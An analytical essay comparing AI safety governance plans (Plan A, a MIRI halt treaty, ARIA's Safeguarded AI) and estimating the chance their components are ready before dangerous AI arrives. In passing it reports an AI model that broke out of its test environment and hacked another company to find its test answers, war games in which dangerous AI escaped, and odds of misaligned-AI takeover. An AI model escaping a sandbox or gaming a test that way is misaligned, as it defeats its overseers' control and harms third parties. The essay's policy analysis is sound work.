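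Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, says he first thought Plan A required too many unlikely things to go right. He then decided this showed how hard the problem was, and that Plan A was the best plan available.

Kokotajlo argues that writing such a detailed story exposes problems that a short proposal can hide. He calls this "scenario scrutiny", and says that many plans prove unworkable once someone works out how to carry them out. Much of the criticism supports him. Critics pointed out that the lie detectors arrive after the deals that depend on them, which they could not have done if the proposal had been only "make deals with AI systems". The drawback, which Richard Ngo raised, is that readers can't easily tell which events are recommendations and which were included for realism. A published supplement is meant to separate the two.

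### Regulating at home first

Kokotajlo has since told both interviewers that he wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies before approaching China. Many Americans want regulation whatever China does, and he thinks the Chinese government would take the offer more seriously if the United States had already accepted limits on its own companies.

His main suggestion is that AI companies should use at least 80% of their computing power to serve customers and no more than 20% for research and training. He thinks they now use perhaps half for research and training. He guesses that the limit would slow progress by 25% to 50%, so 12 months of progress would take 16 to 24. The limit would be fairly easy to enforce, because inspectors would only need to know roughly what each data centre was doing. He expects China to catch up only slightly, because Chinese companies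 get many of their ideas from American ones.

Timing is also a problem, because the deal in the scenario comes in 2029. When he gave the interview in July 2026, Kokotajlo thought there was an even chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, which would make the deal too late. The AI Futures Project has since shortened its forecasts. If the shorter forecasts are right, the components dated 2029 in the table would have to be ready in 2027. A domestic law is a more plausible first step on that timetable because Congress can pass one without waiting for Beijing, but even laws that Congress passes quickly often take years to put into practice.

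### An agreement to halt development

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at MIRI, propose a stricter agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban research that brings superintelligence closer, but people would keep access to today's safe applications. The coalition would enforce the limits by tracking chips and checking how their owners use them.

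This plan has fewer components than Plan A. It doesn't need a dividend or a robot cap, because it doesn't allow the AI progress that would make them necessary, and it sets no date for solving alignment. But almost everything it does need must be in place from the start. The ban on research has to work as well as the limits on training, because better methods let researchers do more with the same computing power.

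That ban is probably the hardest part to verify. Inspectors can count chips, but a new training method may be known to only a few people. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is a discouraging precedent. It has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union helped to negotiate it but secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years afterwards.

Plan A expresses some sympathy for a complete halt. Kokotajlo says he might prefer one if he were convinced that countries could make stable deals lasting decades. He doubts they could, which is partly why Plan A allows more progress.

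Plan A lets computing power grow but tries to hold back improvements in AI methods. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter who had worked on the project suggested the reverse, with tight limits on chips and little attempt to control ideas, and thought that in many cases this alone could gain 15 to 30 years. It would avoid the difficult ban on research and leave much less new hardware to worry about if the deal collapsed. Another commenter thought that any limit on data centres would be insufficient, because researchers might publish a method that produced dangerous AI on modest hardware. Someone replied that restricting what researchers can say would also make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe.

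### A plan led by technical work

David Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture, proposed in December 2022, depends much more on mathematics than on diplomacy. Researchers would first build a detailed mathematical model of the part of the world in which an AI system would act. People would then specify the unacceptable outcomes in the same formal language. The AI would have to supply a proof that its actions were acceptably unlikely to cause any of these outcomes in the model. A simpler program would check the proof before anyone let the AI act.

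The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024 to develop this approach, with Dalrymple as its director. The original design had three parts: a language and tools for writing the models, AI systems that could use them, and trials in fields such as energy networks.

Each part depends on the one before it, so delays would add up. Nobody can train an AI to use a modelling language that doesn't exist, and a full trial needs both the language and the trained AI. The closest precedents are large software projects, which have fat-tailed overruns. This plan also needs new mathematics, which nobody can schedule reliably.

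AI might greatly speed up the proofs, since a computer can check them. Checking whether the model matches the world is much harder. That may be manageable for a power grid, where engineers understand the equipment well, but an AI that gave advice to millions of people would need a model of how those people might respond.

The work would still be useful if it fell short, because a provably safe controller for a power grid is worth having on its own. But preventing a catastrophe would also require stopping other developers from using AI systems without proofs of safety. The technical programme doesn't provide a way to do that, so a complete plan based on it would also need laws or a treaty.

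### Meeting a deadline and moving it

Safeguarded AI has to be ready before dangerous AI arrives. Plan A and the MIRI agreement are designed to delay that arrival, so only their first components have to be ready by the time dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived.

As an invented example, suppose a plan has three independent components, each with a 20% chance of being ready by 2030 and an 80% chance by 2040. If all three are due in 2030, the chance of having them all is 0.8%. Now suppose one of them is an agreement that, if ready by 2030, moves the deadline for the other two to 2040. The agreement still has a 20% chance of being ready by 2030, but the other two now have an 80% chance each, so the chance of having all three is 12.8%, or 16 times as high. That chance can't exceed 20%, because the plan still needs the agreement by 2030.

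The agreement also has to last. If it has a 70% chance of surviving until 2040, the 12.8% falls to about 9%. Alexander gives reasons why a slowdown can't last forever. Arms control treaties tend to break down eventually. The AI Futures Project thinks a country that had hidden 1.5% of its chips could use them to build dangerous AI in a little over a decade. Better chips and methods would gradually put such AI within reach of smaller groups. He concludes that people should aim to finish the work within a decade or two, which is later than the old deadline but no easier to predict.

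| Plan | What must be ready first | Effect on the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | A deal, chip records, a checked halt to training | Moves it from 2030 to 2040 in the scenario |
| MIRI agreement | A treaty, training limits, chip tracking, a research ban | Postpones it for as long as the treaty works |
| American limit on research computing | One law and basic inspections | Adds 4 to 12 months for each year remaining |
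| Safeguarded AI | A modelling language and AI that can use it | None |

The American limit gains the least time, but it needs the fewest people to agree. It could also give negotiators longer to reach a deal with China, and that deal could gain the years that alignment research needs.

Political will may come too late for any of these agreements. In several of Kokotajlo's war games, the American and Chinese players agreed to shut down their data centres, but usually only after a dangerous AI had escaped. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggests choosing warning signs now, such as unemployment above 25%, and agreeing to consider a slowdown if enough of them occur. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts anyone would honour such an agreement, because people have already ignored many warning signs they once called obvious red lines.

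Governments can prepare without making such a promise. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress. If both countries had chip records and tested monitoring equipment before a crisis, they could implement a deal in much less time than the 6 to 18 months Kokotajlo allows for a crash programme.

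## Estimating the chance that an alignment plan is ready in time

Consider a plan with three components: a safety technique that works on very capable AI, a US–China agreement with working inspections, and an economic arrangement that pays for the research and compensates companies that lose money. Assume that the plan needs all three by the same hard deadline. A forecaster can estimate the chance that it will be ready in three steps:

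1. estimate the chance that each component is ready by each of several dates;
2. combine these into a joint chance for each date; and
3. weight the joint chances by how likely the deadline is to fall at each date.

Many of the inputs below are judgements. Readers who disagree with one can replace it and redo the arithmetic.

### Step 1: each component separately

The table gives a central estimate for each component, with a plausible range in brackets.

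| Ready by the end of | 2027 | 2029 | 2032 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety technique | 10% (2–25%) | 25% (5–45%) | 40% (15–65%) | 60% (30–85%) |
| US–China agreement | 3% (1–8%) | 10% (4–20%) | 25% (10–40%) | 50% (25–65%) |
| Economic arrangement | 15% (5–30%) | 40% (20–60%) | 60% (40–80%) | 80% (60–90%) |

The reference class for the agreement is the seven nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia. None was in force within 13 months of the start of talks, which is roughly the time left until the end of 2027. Three of the seven (43%) were in force within about three years of the start of talks, no others within six, and five (71%) within fourteen. The estimate assumes that serious talks on an AI agreement have yet to begin, so it multiplies these shares by a guess at the chance that talks start early enough. That guess is 25% for the 2029 date,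 60% for 2032 and 70% for 2040. The 3% estimate for 2027 allows for an emergency deal faster than any of the seven treaties.

The Dodd-Frank Act is the closest precedent for the economic arrangement. Of the rules whose deadlines had passed, regulators had finished 38% after two years and 71% after five. Paying out money is simpler than regulating banks, which is a reason to raise the estimate. But Congress had already passed Dodd-Frank when that count began, and it may never pass a law to fund an alignment plan. These two adjustments roughly cancel for 2029, but the need for a new law lowers the estimate for 2032.

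The estimate for the safety technique has the widest range because there are no finished projects to compare it with. OpenAI's planned four-year attempt ended after ten months, and Amodei bet that interpretability would reliably diagnose problems sometime between 2030 and 2035. The central estimate gives even odds that the technique will be ready by about 2036, just after that period, because problems still have to be fixed once they are diagnosed. The date would be later if AI weren't likely to do much of the research.

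### Step 2: all three together

The chance that all the components succeed depends on how strongly they tend to succeed or fail together. The middle row below uses the common-factor model with a correlation of 0.5, slightly rounded.

| All three ready by the end of | 2027 | 2029 | 2032 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.05% | 1% | 6% | 24% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 1% | 5% | 15% | 35% |
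| Highest possible | 3% | 10% | 25% | 50% |

Nobody has measured this correlation. It is probably above zero, because political will affects both the agreement and the money, but well below one, because the technique depends less on politics.

### Step 3: when the deadline falls

The deadline is the arrival of AI dangerous enough that the plan has to be working. If t stands for a period in which it might arrive, the chance that the plan is ready is

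P = Σ P(deadline in period t) × P(all components ready by t).

The second factor should be the chance that the plan is ready, given that the deadline falls in that period. If AI progress stalled until the late 2030s, governments would have more time, but also less help from AI and less reason to hurry.

Some recent forecasts put the deadline very close. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. They also think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They define this as the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without AI ones. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, which is the right assumption when setting a deadline for an alignment plan.

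They reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives a superhuman AI researcher in the second half of 2027. Extending the productivity gains that AI company staff report gives mid-2028. Their own model gives February 2027 when they keep only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

That METR estimate influenced the forecast more than any other factor, and it is uncertain. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article about the forecast, METR's central estimate of the speedup at Anthropic was 1.9 times, but other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speedup, but called that figure a guess.

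The forecasters first overestimated the pace of AI progress and then underestimated it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later revised to about 75%. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo then moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* in August made only small changes. Under even the most aggressive version of the model, there was less than a 4% chance of the speedup that METR's report implied three months later.

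Other people expect more time. In August, Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Thomas Larsen, who led the work on Plan A, had a median date of 2030 for superintelligence. Earlier this year, some forecasters still had medians in the late 2030s.

For illustration, suppose the chance that the deadline falls by the end of 2027 is 50%, the middle of the 35–65% range. Suppose the remaining 50% is split as follows, with the chances of joint delivery taken from the middle row above.

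| Deadline | Chance of this deadline | Chance all three are ready | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 2028–2029 | 25% | 5% | 1.25% |
| 2030–2032 | 15% | 15% | 2.25% |
| Later | 10% | 35% | 3.5% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **7.5%** |

About three-quarters of the 7.5% comes from the last two periods, although the deadline has only a 25% chance of falling in them. Most of the plan's chance of success therefore comes from cases where dangerous AI takes longer than these forecasters expect. The 7.5% is also slightly too high, because it is based on readiness at the end of each period, and the deadline could fall at the beginning.

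### Which inputs matter most

Each row below changes one thing and leaves the rest as they were.

| Change | Chance of being ready |
|---|---|
| No change | 7.5% |
| Components independent | 4% |
| Components as correlated as possible | 13% |
| Every component at the bottom of its range | 2% |
| Every component at the top of its range | 16% |
| Earlier deadline (weights of 65, 20, 10 and 5%) | 5% |
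| Later deadline (35, 25, 20 and 20%) | 12% |
| Much later deadline (5, 10, 15 and 70%) | 27% |
| Plan doesn't need the economic arrangement | 8% |
| Plan doesn't need the technique | 10% |
| Plan doesn't need the agreement | 16% |

The date of the deadline makes the biggest difference. The "much later" row roughly represents someone whose median estimate for the deadline is in the late 2030s. That person should put the plan's chance of being ready in time at more than three times the original estimate. People who agree about treaties, regulators and research can therefore still disagree a lot about the plan's chances because they expect different deadlines.

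The deadline might also come before AI can beat experts at everything. Lifland and colleagues don't think companies are on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and they consider it very dangerous to let a misaligned one improve itself. If the deadline is the arrival of such a system, the "earlier" row is closer to their view. But if developers could keep the system under control for a few years, the deadline would come later.

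The agreement matters most because it is the component least likely to be ready. Removing the economic arrangement from the plan hardly improves the chance of being ready in time, because the arrangement is usually ready when the other two components are.

The total chance that the plan is ready in time is hard to raise above 50% without changing the deadline. If there is a 50% chance that the plan is needed by the end of 2027, and a 1% chance that it is ready by then, the total would be only 50.5% even if the plan were certain to be ready for any later deadline.

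### The Plan A team's own odds

The 5–20% chance that the AI Futures Project gives to Plan A or something like it looks similar to the 7.5%, but it measures a different event. There are three events to keep apart:

- Adoption: governments decide to carry out the plan.
- Punctual delivery: the components are ready by the deadline.
- Success: the plan prevents a catastrophe.

The AI Futures Project's figure is the chance of adoption, while the three-step estimate is the chance of delivery on time. Multiplying the two would be a mistake because the chance of a US–China agreement already includes the chance that both governments want one.

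A plan that is ready in time may still fail. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even with Plan A. If the same risk applied to the three-component plan, the chance that it would be ready in time and then work would be about 6.4% (0.075 × 0.85).

Eli Lifland, another of Plan A's authors, has compared it with the alternatives. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports his estimates and the range of odds that five of the authors gave for each plan being carried out.

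| Plan | Chance it happens | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified US–China slowdown | 3–15% | 72% | 42% |
| B: sabotage China's AI programme | 8–15% | 50% | 25% |
| C+: domestic regulation without a deal | 8–25% | 45% | 25% |
| C: leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 40% | 20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 25% | 10% |

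The 3–15% estimate for Plan A is lower than the 5–20% for "something like it", perhaps because the latter covers more outcomes. Lifland's 72% implies a 28% chance of takeover, almost twice Kokotajlo's chance of catastrophe. They may define the bad outcome differently or simply disagree. Lifland said he was "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but was confident that Plan A was much better than B, C or D. He helped write Plan A, so readers may want to discount that confidence somewhat.

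His outcome figures assume that people start attempting each plan in early 2029, and they cover both good and bad attempts. A plan delivered completely and on time should therefore have a higher chance of success than these figures indicate. If the forecasts made in November are right, an attempt that begins in 2029 may be too late.

### Objections to the estimate

Three steps of arithmetic can't turn guesses into evidence, and the decimal place in 7.5% is meaningless. With the same deadline weights, someone could defend anything from about 2% to 16% by moving all the component chances in one direction. But a person who says only that a plan is "ambitious but achievable" is also relying on guesses about treaties and deadlines, and nobody can check them because they are unstated. Writing the numbers down lets a critic argue that the chance of talks starting in time should be 50% rather than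 25%, and see that this change alone wouldn't affect the conclusion much.

The estimate also counts a plan that delivers two of its three components as a complete failure, which could badly understate the plan's value. Lifland's figures give an idea of how much partial delivery might be worth. Moving from a race (Plan D) to Plan A raises the chance of avoiding takeover by 47 percentage points, while moving to domestic regulation alone raises it by 20. More than 40% of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on China.

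Suppose the full plan has a 7.5% chance of being ready and is worth 47 points if it is. Its expected benefit is then 3.5 points. Domestic regulation alone, at the authors' odds of 8–25%, has an expected benefit of 1.6 to 5 points, so it could be worth as much in expectation as the full plan. This depends on the parts being useful separately, and half an inspection system might be worth much less than half as much as a whole one.

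A crisis could make governments far more willing to act. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to find the answers to its test. According to Lawfare host Kevin Frazier, Kokotajlo then raised his chance for Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered his chance for a race from 30% to 20%. Most of the probability he took from the race therefore went to options less ambitious than Plan A.

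A bigger shock might raise the total more. Suppose a crisis in 2028 doubled the agreement's chance of being ready by 2029 and by 2032, and raised its chance for 2040 from 50% to 75%. The total would rise from 7.5% to about 11%. It wouldn't rise further because half the weight is on a deadline that falls before the crisis.

Public anger could also lead to a different policy. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post thought that politicians would find it simpler to take over the AI companies than to negotiate with China, and that Plan A had neglected this possibility. More political will raises the plan's chances only if people use it to pursue the plan's components.

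The last objection is that publishing a low estimate may discourage the effort that would raise it. Officials who hear "7.5%" might not start talks, which would lower the true chance. The AI Futures Project tries to avoid this by calling Plan A "plausible enough to aim for".

People also need to know when to prepare alternatives, so hiding the estimate would be a poor solution. Asking what extra effort would achieve is more useful. On Lifland's figures, each percentage point of probability that moves from a race to Plan A lowers the chance of takeover by almost half a point. If work on the plan raised its chance of success from 7.5% to 10%, it would still probably fail, but the chance of takeover would fall by about 1.2 percentage points, a reduction very few other projects could match.

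### What this means for the design of plans

The most effective change is to require fewer components at the beginning, especially ones that need a rival's consent. In the example, a plan that could work without the agreement would have a 16% chance of being ready instead of 7.5%. But planners could drop the agreement only if they had another way to stop a less careful developer from building the dangerous system first.

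Plan A instead uses the agreement to postpone the deadline for everything else. If an agreement signed in time always gave the other two components until 2040, the overall chance would rise to about 10%. If the agreement had only a 70% chance of lasting that long, the overall chance would be about 8%. These gains are much smaller than the sixteenfold gain in the earlier invented example, partly because there is so little time to sign the agreement, and partly because, with a correlation of 0.5, governments that sign in time have often already completed the other components.

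Preparation before a crisis could help more. Suppose early work gave the plan a 5% chance of being ready by the end of 2027, which it would otherwise have reached by 2029, and a 15% chance by 2029, which it would otherwise have reached by 2032. The overall chance that the plan is ready in time would then be 12%. Kokotajlo suggested some of this work to 80,000 Hours. Engineers could develop kits that let an existing data centre keep serving customers but prevent it from training new models, and tools that let inspectors audit a company without reading its customers' conversations. Governments could hire people who understand AI.

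He doesn't expect events to follow the plan closely. When asked why people shouldn't just work things out as they go, he said they probably will, but their chance of success depends a lot on how well they have prepared. He compared this to war, saying that wars never go according to plan but an army without a plan is unlikely to win.

A plan should also include a fallback for each component that is likely to be late, and planners should choose it while there is still time to build it. If the agreement isn't ready, the fallback could be a domestic limit on research computing. If the technique isn't ready, it could be a longer pause or tighter control of systems that might be misaligned. If the economic arrangement isn't ready, a temporary payment might do until Congress passes something better. Each fallback needs its own estimate, because one that depends on the same vote in Congress or the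 same untested technique as the component it replaces will probably fail with it.

Finally, the plan should include a condition for switching to a faster option. Forecasters changed their dates substantially between August and November 2026, so a reasonable schedule could become unrealistic within months. A team could review the deadline every three months and decide in advance that, if the chance of dangerous AI within two years passed some level, it would stop waiting for the full agreement and work on whatever could be ready first.
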